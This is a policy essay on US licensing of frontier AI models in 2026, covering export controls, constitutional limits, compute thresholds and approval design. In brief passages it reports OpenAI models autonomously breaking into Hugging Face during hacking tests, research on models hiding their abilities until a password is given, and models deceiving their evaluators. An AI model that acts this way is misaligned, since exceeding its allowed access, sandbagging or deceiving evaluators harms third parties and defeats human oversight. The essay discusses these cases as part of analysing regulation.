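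The open models that worry Washington most come from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, Chinese companies that have no reason to give the NSA their unreleased models. Including American open models in the review would not have changed that. Their exclusion may help American open-weight developers compete with these companies, but some of those developers told Nolan that customers might choose closed models because the government had checked them. Which effect is larger will depend on whether buyers treat the review as a mark of safety. They are a little less likely to do so because the White House insists that it approves nothing.

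### The September accord

The accord that Trump and the AI executives signed on 29 September left safety to the companies. It gave no official the power to refuse a model, but it did not take away the power the Commerce Department had claimed in June.

Six companies later pledged to hire outside safety auditors, which could eventually give officials better evidence than they had about Fable, but the companies have not promised to hold back a model until an auditor is satisfied. The government has apparently kept examining new models since the summer. In December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford wrote that the MONITOR Act would largely formalise current practice.

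### What the government had and what it lacked

A statute that required licences would have to settle nine matters, from the trigger to the appeal. The June letters and the August framework settled some of them:

| Part of a licensing scheme | Export licence, June 2026 | Review framework, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A letter naming two models | A finding by the NSA's director, based on a classified test |
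| Object | Foreign access to those models | Closed models near release |
| Licensor | The Secretary of Commerce | No licensor; several agencies review |
| Standard of proof | None published | None published |
| Deadline | None; the order ran "until further notice" | Up to 30 days of access, with no formal decision at the end |
| Conditions | Three commitments by Anthropic | Security and confidentiality rules for the review |
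| Inspection | Tests by CAISI | Government access to the model |
| Suspension and revocation | The Secretary may restore the requirement | None reported |
| Appeal | None in the letters | None reported |

In June the government had an effective veto and could attach conditions to lifting it, but there was no public standard, no deadline for the government's decision and no route of appeal. Anthropic had no formal proceeding like the one open to a reactor's owner after an NRC shutdown order, so it could only negotiate or go to court. It negotiated. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that one of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, filed a lawsuit.

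Without a standard, it is also hard to tell whether the government treated companies equally. The Department of War had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February, and the two were fighting over the designation in court. Just Security notes that some observers therefore suspected the administration of singling the company out. The request to OpenAI two weeks later is evidence against this, because officials gave the same reason for both actions, the models' hacking ability. But OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order, with a threat of prosecution, three days after launching. A regulator with published criteria would have had to explain this difference, which could reflect hostility to Anthropic, Amazon's report, or OpenAI's readiness to cooperate.

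Representative Trahan, co-author of the FRONTIER Act, argued that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, where people can question it, and not inside the national security apparatus. The NSA knows far more about hacking than a new civilian office would, but its threshold is based on cyber capabilities. A model whose main danger is that it could help someone make a biological weapon might not meet that threshold.

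### Was this a de facto licence?

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, made the fullest case that the administration's steps amount to licensing. Conner accepts that no single step created a licence, but argues that together they let the administration decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Conner also sees the export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to any lab that refuses a "voluntary" request.

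Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than President Biden's AI policy. Lawyers at Spencer Fane also concluded that directives backed by criminal penalties make the voluntary framework coercive in practice.

From 12 to 30 June, the Commerce Department formally required a licence for Fable and Mythos, although only for foreign access, so "de facto" is too weak a description for at least that period. Lutnick announced afterwards that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

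GPT-5.6 is the harder case, and the White House is right that no rule required OpenAI to wait. Conner argues that the company must have noticed what had just happened to Anthropic. The timing fits, but OpenAI had already been discussing the release with officials before the letter of 12 June. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI thought it might have to stagger the launch, but did not expect the government to approve each customer or the launch to start with only about 20 of them. The threat may therefore better explain why OpenAI accepted such tight limits than why it cooperated at all.

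A lab that released a model over the administration's objection would show how voluntary the system is. OpenAI had little reason to try, because a two-week delay is much less damaging than an open-ended shutdown. Any company that has watched a competitor go through such a shutdown will probably make the same calculation, whatever officials say about permission. The practice can therefore be called a de facto licence for the most capable closed models, but a fragile one, because it rests on a threat that a court could remove or a later president could decline to repeat.

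Conner's main worry is abuse. An administration could secretly give one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election, hold back a company while its competitor launches, or demand changes to what a model says about politics. Conner presents these examples as hypothetical and accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Conner proposes a law that lets the executive restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

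Anthropic takes a similar position. On the day it lost its models, it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

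## What the Constitution and existing statutes allow

The Commerce Department took Fable and Mythos offline in June 2026 under an export law. That law gives officials little power over a model that a lab offers only to Americans, and no other existing statute fills the gap, so a general licence would need a new act of Congress. Congress could probably write one that would survive in court, at least for models that labs run on their own servers. Licensing the publication of model weights is legally riskier, because the First Amendment may protect it.

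### When access to a model is an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government require licences for exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export, known as a "deemed export". If an Indian engineer on a work visa opens a controlled design file in San Francisco, for example, the law treats this as an export to India. This rule explains why the June letter covered Anthropic's own foreign staff.

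The letter cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) explains that whether export law reaches an AI model depends on which part of the model officials want to control. Weights fit the law best, because anyone who has them can run the model. But they stay on the lab's servers when a customer uses the model online, so a control on weights would mainly affect the lab's foreign employees. A model's answers might also count as technology if they contain information needed to build something on the control list, such as software for cyberattacks. That would be a better justification for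 blocking those answers than for banning the whole model.

The June letter went further and treated access to the running model as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is a considerable stretch. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release. A Fable user sees only the model's answers. The government could reply that a rival with enough of those answers can use them to train its own model, a method called distillation. But the rules exclude compiled software from deemed exports, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

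BIS also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export. In January 2026 the House voted 369–22 for a bill that would let BIS control remote access, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill strongly suggests that BIS does not already have that power. The Senate text covers only "foreign persons of concern" who use cloud infrastructure, according to IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, so even if enacted it might not support a worldwide licence.

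Under any of these readings, export law doesn't cover an ordinary domestic release. A lab in California that sells access to an American in Ohio is not exporting. An "in-country" transfer, as the regulations use the term, is a transfer within a foreign country. If Anthropic had been able to check its users' nationality in June, it could have kept selling to every citizen and permanent resident. Export law doesn't cover training either, unless foreign employees handle the technology. Most leading labs depend on such employees, which gives officials leverage over the labs but no authority to judge whether a model is safe. The rules also exempt software that is already public, so they are poorly suited to regulating open-weight models.

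No court has ruled on the June letter. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued, dropped its case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The 2018 Act exempts most export decisions from the usual court review of federal agencies, so a future plaintiff would have to show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

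### Supply laws and emergency powers

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put government orders ahead of private ones, allocate scarce materials and demand information from companies. President Biden used it in 2023 to make labs report large training runs, and nobody had challenged his order in court by the time Trump revoked it in 2025. Mark and Scher think the Act, read generously, might also let the president tell cloud providers to serve vetted customers first. But Congress wrote the Act to secure supplies for national defence, and refusing to let a lab release a model restricts supply. Model weights also aren't scarce, since anyone with a copy can make another.

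The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. The Treasury has used it to cut Russians off from some cloud services. Like export law, it does not cover transactions among Americans. Congress also barred its use against "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers, according to the Harvard Law Review.

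The Supreme Court narrowed IEEPA further in *Learning Resources v. Trump* on 20 February 2026. According to Lim (2026), in *What Makes a Question "Major"?*, the Court held that the Act does not authorise tariffs, relying mainly on its text and structure. IEEPA expressly mentions regulating imports, but the Court did not read that as a power to tax them. A president would have an even harder time justifying a licensing system for American AI labs under the Act.

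### Why courts would resist a licence built on old law

Judges used to accept any reasonable agency reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a law means. They can still give weight to an agency's view, partly based on how consistent that view has been. BIS told companies for years that remote access was not an export, so judges would give little weight to a new claim that it is.

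Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic or political significance must also point to clear authorisation from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to reject a federal plan that would have shifted electricity generation away from coal. Mark and Scher have no doubt that it would apply to the approval of AI models. An agency that licensed every frontier model under the Defense Production Act of 1950 would almost certainly lose a court challenge.

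Export controls might be easier to defend under the major questions doctrine. The justices wrote seven opinions in *Learning Resources* and disagreed even about whether the doctrine exists, according to Hunton's *Major Questions Remain About the Major Questions Doctrine*. The dissenters thought it does not apply to foreign affairs, as *Meltdown in the Major Questions Doctrine* explains. If a majority came to agree, that would not help the government defend a domestic licence, but the Commerce Department could more easily defend a letter like the one in June. It would still have to persuade a judge that access is an export.

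### Whether code, weights and answers are speech

Congress can avoid all these problems by passing a new law. Its power over interstate commerce easily covers companies that sell AI across the country. The serious objection is that a licence would restrict speech, and the strength of that objection depends on what the licence controls.

The best-known cases concern computer code. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, needed a licence under the export rules to publish the source code of an encryption program called Snuffle. A district court held in 1996 that the code was speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the licence requirement violated the First Amendment. The court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, the government relaxed its rules, and no binding decision followed.

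Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court said judges should also consider what the code does when it runs. On this reasoning, the source code a lab uses to train a model is probably speech, but the government can still regulate its effects.

It is harder to say whether weights are speech. Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein argue in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* that weights don't carry anyone's message because no human writes them or can read them. Mark and Scher also think courts would probably treat weights as instructions to a machine.

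Paradis (2024) takes the opposite view in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, relying on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). In that case, the Supreme Court treated a social media company's curation of other people's posts as expression, even when algorithms do the curating. Paradis argues that a lab also curates when it chooses a model's training text. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give different answers from one trained on MSNBC. Paradis adds that although people can't read a model's raw data, they can't read the raw data on a CD either, and the law still protects the music.

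The comparison with a CD is weaker than it looks because nobody chose most of the text a model produces, unlike the song on a CD. But Paradis is right that a lab's choices affect how its model answers political questions. A law aimed at those choices would face serious constitutional problems whether or not weights count as speech. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein accept that a ban on AI criticizing the government would be unconstitutional.

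The users of a model may have a better First Amendment claim than the lab. People write with AI, and the Supreme Court recognises a right to receive information as well as to speak. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that people produce with a model. Barthold (2026) goes further in *AI and the First Amendment*, arguing that AI output is itself speech. If either view prevails, a law that keeps a model off the market will deprive its users of a means of expression.

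### Licences and prior restraint

A prior restraint is a government ban on expression before it occurs. Courts distrust prior restraints even when the government could lawfully punish the same expression afterwards. In the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher conclude from the case that the government must show "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to justify an outright ban on publication.

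Courts are more tolerant of permit systems that have fair procedures. The leading case is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman, who managed a cinema in Baltimore, showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. A court convicted him, although the state admitted that the film would have passed. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction and set out what a censor must do:

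- approve the film within a short, fixed period or go to court to stop it;
- carry the burden of proving that the film is unprotected;
- make sure that a judge can decide quickly.

Later cases also require clear standards, so that officials can't refuse a permit because they dislike the applicant's views. A permit system unrelated to content, such as one for large gatherings in a park, needs these standards but not the other safeguards.

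An AI licence could include both content-neutral and content-based requirements. A check that the model's weights are secure against theft doesn't depend on what the model writes, but a test of whether it will explain how to make a virus more contagious does. If a court considered the test content-based, it would apply strict scrutiny, under which a law must serve a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. A content-neutral rule needs only an important interest and a reasonable fit with that interest.

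Senator Romney's 2024 bill would have been hard to defend under *Freedman*, because a lab could have spent 185 days appealing a prohibition within the Commerce Department, a long time to restrain speech.

### The argument for licensing and its weakest point

Mark and Scher conclude in their 2025 paper that approval regulation for AI models is constitutional. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of catastrophe from AI, but the paper takes the opposing arguments seriously and advises lawmakers to assume a high level of First Amendment protection. It treats a licence as a permit system, which can be constitutional if its procedures are fair. It also argues that safety tests mainly target dangerous conduct, such as seeking power or helping to build weapons, rather than opinions.

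If a court applied strict scrutiny anyway, Mark and Scher would rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups even training in peaceful conflict resolution. The government did not have to prove that an attack on the United States was imminent. By analogy, Congress could stop a lab from publishing a model that would help terrorists make a biological weapon. Mark and Scher thought in 2025 that some judges might find loss of control too speculative. The government has better evidence now, since OpenAI's agents have broken into another company's systems.

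They expect more trouble from procedure than from the First Amendment. A new agency has to write rules before it can license anyone, and a major rule normally goes through White House review, public comment and a final White House review. With the longer of the usual comment periods, these steps could take:

90 + 60 + 90 = 240 days

That excludes the time needed to draft the rule and answer the comments. By then, labs might have released several new models. Congress can shorten the process in the statute, and Mark and Scher urge it to do so.

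Paradis makes the best argument against them, that any law on the size, development or distribution of language models must survive strict scrutiny. If a model failed its test because it would help with one dangerous experiment, refusing the licence would also block all the lawful essays, translations and programs that people would have produced with it. The government would have to explain why a filter on dangerous requests was not enough. Mark and Scher acknowledge that safety training can worsen a model's political biases. Officials who set the tests might therefore unintentionally influence what models write about politics.

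Congress can answer the censorship claim well for a model on a lab's own servers by making the filter a condition of the licence and letting officials refuse only if the filter fails. With open weights, users can remove the safeguards, so refusing a licence may be the only measure that works. But refusal would forbid publication itself, which makes the censorship claim much stronger. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that the Court's rulings leave a narrow path to regulating such models. Mark and Scher's confidence therefore seems justified for hosted models but too high for open ones.

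### Could a state license AI labs?

States already license doctors, barbers and insurers, and they don't need permission from Congress to license another business. The First Amendment limits the states as it limits Congress. Courts also infer from Congress's power over interstate commerce that a state may not discriminate against businesses from other states or burden their trade excessively.

In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. New York could probably rely on this decision to require a licence before any lab offered a frontier model to New Yorkers. It would have much more difficulty requiring one for a lab that trained a model in Texas and did not offer it to New Yorkers. California could license training within its own borders, but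 a lab could avoid the requirement by renting computers elsewhere. Labs would also complain that they could not satisfy many different state regulators at once, but after *Ross* they would probably have to prove a substantial burden on interstate trade.

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, partly on the ground that they interfere with interstate commerce. The order also threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. Only a court or Congress, not the president, can displace a state statute, and several pending bills would do so. The order does not make a state licence illegal, but it does make one more expensive to adopt and defend.

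A state can also ask a judge for something close to a licence. Florida's attorney general has sued to bar OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Such an order would bind only one company, and a judge would have to supervise it without an expert agency's help.

### What a licensing statute would need

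Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building First Amendment protections into any licence for weights, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. That is sensible, because Congress would lose more if a court struck down the statute than it would by adding the protections. A bill with a good chance of surviving review would:

- expressly let the agency refuse permission to train, use, offer or publish a covered model, and expressly delegate any term that the agency is supposed to define;
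- name the dangers that justify refusal, record the evidence for them, and forbid officials to consider a model's political opinions;
- publish the level of danger at which a model fails, even if the test questions stay secret;
- set a short deadline, after which the lab may release the model unless the government has gone to court;
- require written reasons for a refusal, and make the government defend them before a judge within weeks;
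- allow emergency suspensions, with a hearing soon afterwards;
- put the rules for security, hosted models and published weights in separate sections, so that a court could strike down one and leave the others.

The deadline and the burden of proof would make this a weaker licence than the one for drugs. A drug company has to prove its case, and it can't sell the drug until the FDA approves it. If AI models count as speech, courts may require the government to prove its case instead, and let the lab release the model if the government misses the deadline. Congress could make the licence somewhat stronger by counting the deadline from the day a lab has submitted all the required test results, much as the FDA and the NRC first check that an application is complete. The lab would then have to produce the evidence, though the government would still have to show a judge why it was inadequate.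 The statute would also have to limit how long officials could spend on the completeness check, or they could use it to delay a model indefinitely.

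## The design choices compared

Anyone drafting a licence for AI labs has to decide what it covers, what brings a company under it, who does the checking, what counts as good enough, and how long a decision may take. American law and the recent AI bills answer these questions in very different ways:

| Case | What it covers | Trigger | Who checks | Standard | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactors | Site, design, company and operators | Building or running a commercial reactor | NRC staff | "Reasonable assurance of adequate protection" | Target of 18 months; silence means no |
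| New drugs | One product for one use | Selling a new drug | FDA staff, using the company's trials | Safe and effective, usually in two trials | Targets of 6 to 10 months; silence means no |
| Pathogen laboratories | One site, its agents and its activities | Possessing a listed agent | Federal inspectors | Detailed safety and security rules | None; some applicants wait years |
| Banks | The company | Operating as a bank | Federal and state examiners | Capital ratios and examiners' grades | Supervision continues indefinitely |
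| Aircraft | Design, factory and each aircraft | A new or changed design | Mostly the manufacturer's employees | An agreed list of rules, with limits on failure rates | A schedule agreed for each project |
| Romney bill, 2024 | Release of one model | 10^26 operations, plus general or sensitive uses | A Commerce Department office | No "insufficiently mitigated" weapons or cyber risks | 95 days to prohibit a release |
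| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | One AI system | 10^26 operations | The Energy Department | No pass mark | None |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | The largest labs' safeguards | 10^26 operations, plus revenue and spending | A licensed private body | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | None, because nobody approves releases |
| AI Safety Board bill, 2026 | The lab and each new model | Being a frontier developer | A federal board | Standards the board would write | 45 days of access before release |
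| Export licence, June 2026 | Foreign access to two models | A letter from the Commerce Secretary | The Commerce Department | None published | None |

Congress couldn't copy any of these regulatory systems in full. Drugs and aircraft have the most exact standards, but these products stay much the same for years. Banks and pathogen laboratories change all the time, so their regulators judge the organisation and learn less about any particular danger.

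### Compute, money or capability

Most of the AI bills use training compute as their trigger, usually 10^26 operations. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which is a reason to doubt that figure (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*). According to Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, some of these models advanced the frontier, and many used considerably less than 10^26 operations, as reported in the Chinese news article *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), posted on LessWrong, points out that the compute figures include reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code.

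A law that licensed each model above 10^26 would therefore have missed most of the year's Claude models. It might still have covered the most capable ones, since someone replying to backslashN noted that Mythos and Fable could have exceeded that threshold. Licensing the company would work better. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, one model above the threshold makes a lab a frontier developer, but the lab would not have to publish a report on each model below it.

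McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. The company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so it expects the change to affect it more than most of them.

A lower threshold would buy some time. *Certified Safe* reported in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a tenfold fall takes:

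8 × log₂(10) ≈ 27 months

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year, which would shorten this to 15 months. After that, a lab could train a model as capable as today's 10^26 models without crossing the new line either.

The lower threshold, 10^25 operations, would also cover many more companies. Renting 25,000 chips at $2 an hour each for 116 days, enough to reach 10^26 operations, costs about $139 million. Reaching 10^25 costs about $14 million. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26. The research group Epoch AI concludes that a regulator using compute thresholds must either cope with many models or raise the threshold over time. But raising it exempts models that may be dangerous.

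Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold that would cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. They expected it to cover about 14 to 16 models a year, a manageable and fairly steady number. But a model could escape the law once bigger ones appeared, even if it could still help someone make a weapon. Officials would also have to know the size of the largest run, which labs usually keep secret. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends compute as a trigger but recommends that regulators update the figure and combine it with other measures.

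The alternatives catch different companies. Take three invented labs, each with a model that could help someone make a biological weapon:

| Invented lab | Over 10^26 operations? | Spends over $1 billion a year? | Earns over $500 million a year? | Would a capability test catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient giant: 8 × 10^25 operations, $5 billion spent, $10 billion earned | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
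| Private lab: 3 × 10^26 operations, $5 billion spent, nothing sold | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if the lab tests or reports the model |
| Cheap follower: 10^25 operations, $200 million spent, $50 million earned | No | No | No | Yes, if anyone tests the model |

Revenue is the easiest figure to audit, but a revenue test misses a lab that keeps its model for its own use, while a spending test covers it. The FRONTIER Act, which combines compute, revenue and spending tests, would place no duties on the large but efficient company and only the lightest on the lab with the private model. A law that applied to any company meeting either the compute test or the spending test would cover both.

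Only a test of the model itself catches a developer that matches the leading labs at low cost, and the test can't be run until the model exists. Ho and colleagues observe that most benchmarks also become too easy within years or even months. They offer a statistical method that places models and benchmarks on a single scale, even when the models were evaluated on different tests. Congress could use a score on such a scale as the trigger, but the scale measures general ability, which is only loosely related to danger.

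In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan discusses another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. A lower loss generally means a stronger model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed in November that labs agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models.

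Loss would make a useful warning sign. A lab can measure it during training, and an efficient lab could not avoid crossing a loss threshold just by using less compute. But loss doesn't reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning, so two models with the same loss can differ greatly in what they can do. Officials could compare labs' figures only if every lab measured loss on the same text.

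The best trigger for licensing is probably a combination in which companies above a compute or spending threshold are covered automatically and officials can add a smaller developer if its model fails a published capability test. Officials would still miss some dangerous small models, because nobody can test every model.

### Before training or before release

Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that it had detected an autonomous attack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #78*, 2026). OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of unreleased models (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, 2026).

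A deployment licence would not have covered this work, because OpenAI had not deployed the models. Such a licence might even make these accidents more likely, because a lab that must prove its model safe before release has to run more such tests. A development licence could have set conditions for the tests, such as cutting the machines off from the internet and having people watch the agents. But inspectors might still have approved a flawed set-up, as the inspections at Dugway failed to expose its poor test for live anthrax.

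Officials who decide early have to rely on forecasts of what the model will do. If they wait until release, they can test the finished model, but a refusal then wastes the whole training budget. Utilities faced the same risk of a late refusal before the NRC created its combined licence.

Outside evaluators working inside the lab could cover the time between the two decisions. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed principles for AI legislation that include evaluators with employee-like access. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic announced plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations to check its safety practices and report incidents. These evaluators would resemble the NRC's resident inspectors, except that the arrangement is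 voluntary and the company could withdraw. A licence could make such access compulsory.

### A scheme with two approval gates

Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes both kinds of licence, with a Training Authorization before training and a deployment card before release, for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A new agency, the Federal AI Administration, would run the scheme, and a board of officials and independent experts would decide each application.

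The lab's forecast would cover the model's abilities at several points during training, with a margin of error for each. If the lab forecast too high, it would have to pay for unnecessary precautions, and if it forecast too low, the board could demand stronger ones or pause the training. This would give the lab good reason to forecast honestly, and officials would learn early if a model was surprising its developers.

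The agency would have full access to the finished model and could repeat a sample of the lab's safety tests without telling the lab which ones. Any use the deployment card didn't allow would be illegal. After release, the lab would have to report incidents, accept inspections and keep testing the model, because new tools can make an old model more dangerous.

*Certified Safe* assesses 12 practical problems with this scheme and judges that five need significant further work:

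- **Secret use.** A lab could copy a model for its own engineers as soon as the supervised training ended, or show officials one model and release another. Researchers have shown that a model can hide its abilities until someone enters a password. Volkswagen did something similar with 11 million vehicles, whose software reduced emissions only during laboratory tests. It admitted this after an employee defied supervisors and told regulators, which is one reason Salvador wants better protection for whistleblowers.
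- **Incomplete requirements.** Regulators might guard only against the kinds of harm they have already seen. Separate safeguards could also fail together in ways that a list of separate dangers would miss.
- **Unreliable tests.** Even with a complete list, the lab would need a dependable way to show that the model satisfied each item.
- **A decaying threshold.** *Certified Safe* cites a projection that a model as capable as those at the threshold, which cost more than $150 million to train in 2024, would cost only $1 million by 2028.
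- **Delay.** The process could slow American labs enough to cost the country its lead.

Salvador worried much less about secret training, because only a few data centres could handle such large runs. Kaplan's figures weaken that argument, and backslashN sees them as bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. But a run of 8 × 10^25 operations would still occupy 25,000 chips for about 93 days, which is hard to hide.

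Safety tests can also cause harm themselves, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. *Certified Safe* recommends running dangerous experiments in a protected environment, but doesn't list the failure of that environment as a main problem.

### Rules, principles and safety cases

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha et al.) assesses whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing are feasible for AI. The paper points out that a licensing agency needs criteria for granting and revoking licences, often in advance. Drafters can write these criteria as fixed rules, as broad principles, or as a duty to make a convincing argument.

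Aviation relies heavily on fixed rules. For example, once a twin-engine airliner has climbed 400 feet after take-off, it must be able to keep climbing at a gradient of at least 1.2%. The manufacturer knows exactly what to prove, and the FAA can check the result with a test flight. A similar AI rule might require a model to refuse 99.9% of the dangerous requests on an official list. But labs would train their models to pass the test, and attackers would find requests that aren't on the list. Fixed rules work better for security, because an inspector can check who has access to a model's weights or whether a test machine is connected to the internet.

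A principle, such as the NRC's "reasonable assurance", needs less revision as technology changes. *Certified Safe* suggests that early requirements for AI may have to rely more on principles, because regulators have so little experience. But under a principle, a lab can't tell in advance whether it will pass, and an official who dislikes the lab has more room to refuse a license. A vague standard would also be harder to defend under the First Amendment.

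A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have used such arguments for submarines and railways. The developer divides its main claim into smaller ones until it can support each with evidence. For example, a lab might claim that its model won't help a terrorist make a virus more contagious. It could support this by arguing that its filters block the relevant requests, that it would notice repeated attempts to defeat them, and that thieves couldn't steal the weights. The regulator can then look for the weakest claim.

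Some researchers have proposed giving each claim a probability. Suppose the argument needs 30 independent claims to be true, and each is 99% likely:

0.99^30 ≈ 0.74

The whole argument then has a 26% chance of containing at least one false claim. Extra layers of protection can help, because the model may stay safe when one fails, but only if the same attack doesn't defeat them all.

A safety case still needs a definition of "safe enough". The FAA limits the expected number of casualties from a commercial space launch to 0.0001, but nobody can calculate a comparable figure for a frontier model with any confidence. *Certified Safe* mentions the alternative of ruling out clearly unacceptable risks and reducing the rest as far as is reasonably practicable. This would be stricter than the FRONTIER Act's comparison of benefits and risks, because even a very useful model would need every reasonably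 practicable precaution.

The tests behind any of these standards are much better at showing that a model can do something dangerous than at showing that it can't, because someone may later find a better prompt or connect the model to better tools. *Certified Safe* therefore recommends that testers look for a model's worst behaviour, using every method that will be available to its users. Even this could miss dangers, since some models have deceived their evaluators in experiments. Officials could therefore have some confidence in refusing a model that failed a good test, but much less in approving one that passed.

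The most practical standard for now would combine fixed rules for security and containment with a safety case for each serious danger. Officials could replace parts of the safety cases with fixed rules as tests for those dangers improved.

### One application, from start to finish

Salvador's scheme doesn't set firm deadlines for the agency, so suppose Congress added some. An invented lab plans 100 days of training and 30 days of testing. Without a licence, it could start on 4 January 2027 and release the model on 14 May. With both gates, the timetable might be:

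| Date in 2027 | What happens | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January | The lab applies to train the model | – |
| 19 January | The agency confirms that the application is complete | 15 |
| 18 February | The agency authorises training, which begins at once | 30 |
| 29 May | Training ends and the parties agree on the release requirements | 100 |
| 28 June | The lab finishes its tests and submits the results | 30 |
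| 12 August | The agency issues a deployment card | 45 |

The licence delays the release by 90 days, but the lab could avoid half of that by applying on 20 November 2026, while its chips were still training an earlier model. It could then begin training the new model on 4 January and release it on 28 June, delayed only by the 45-day review at the end.

Problems during training would add to this. If the model did much better than forecast in March, the board might pause training for two weeks to check the lab's security. Leaving a cluster of 25,000 chips idle for that long, at $1.2 million a day, would cost the lab $16.8 million.

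A late failure could cause a longer delay. Suppose reviewers discover on 7 August, day 40 of the final review, that users can easily get past one of the model's safeguards. The lab fixes the problem, repeats the affected tests and resubmits on 21 August. If the law lets the clock resume with five days left, the agency must decide by 26 August. If the clock restarts, the deadline becomes 5 October. Five days may be too short to examine a changed model, but another 45 would discourage labs from fixing faults they found themselves. A separate limit of perhaps 15 days for corrections would be better.

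*Certified Safe* assumed that labs release a new generation of models every one to two years. A 45-day review would take up only 6% to 12% of that cycle. But the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) that Neon, released on 18 November, was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks. If Google DeepMind had submitted Neon for a 45-day review that day, it could not have released the model until 2 January 2027.

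Four releases in seven weeks are about 16 days apart. If Google DeepMind kept up that pace, the number of its models under review at any time would be about:

45 ÷ 16 ≈ 3

Six labs releasing at the same rate would give the agency about 17 models to examine at once.

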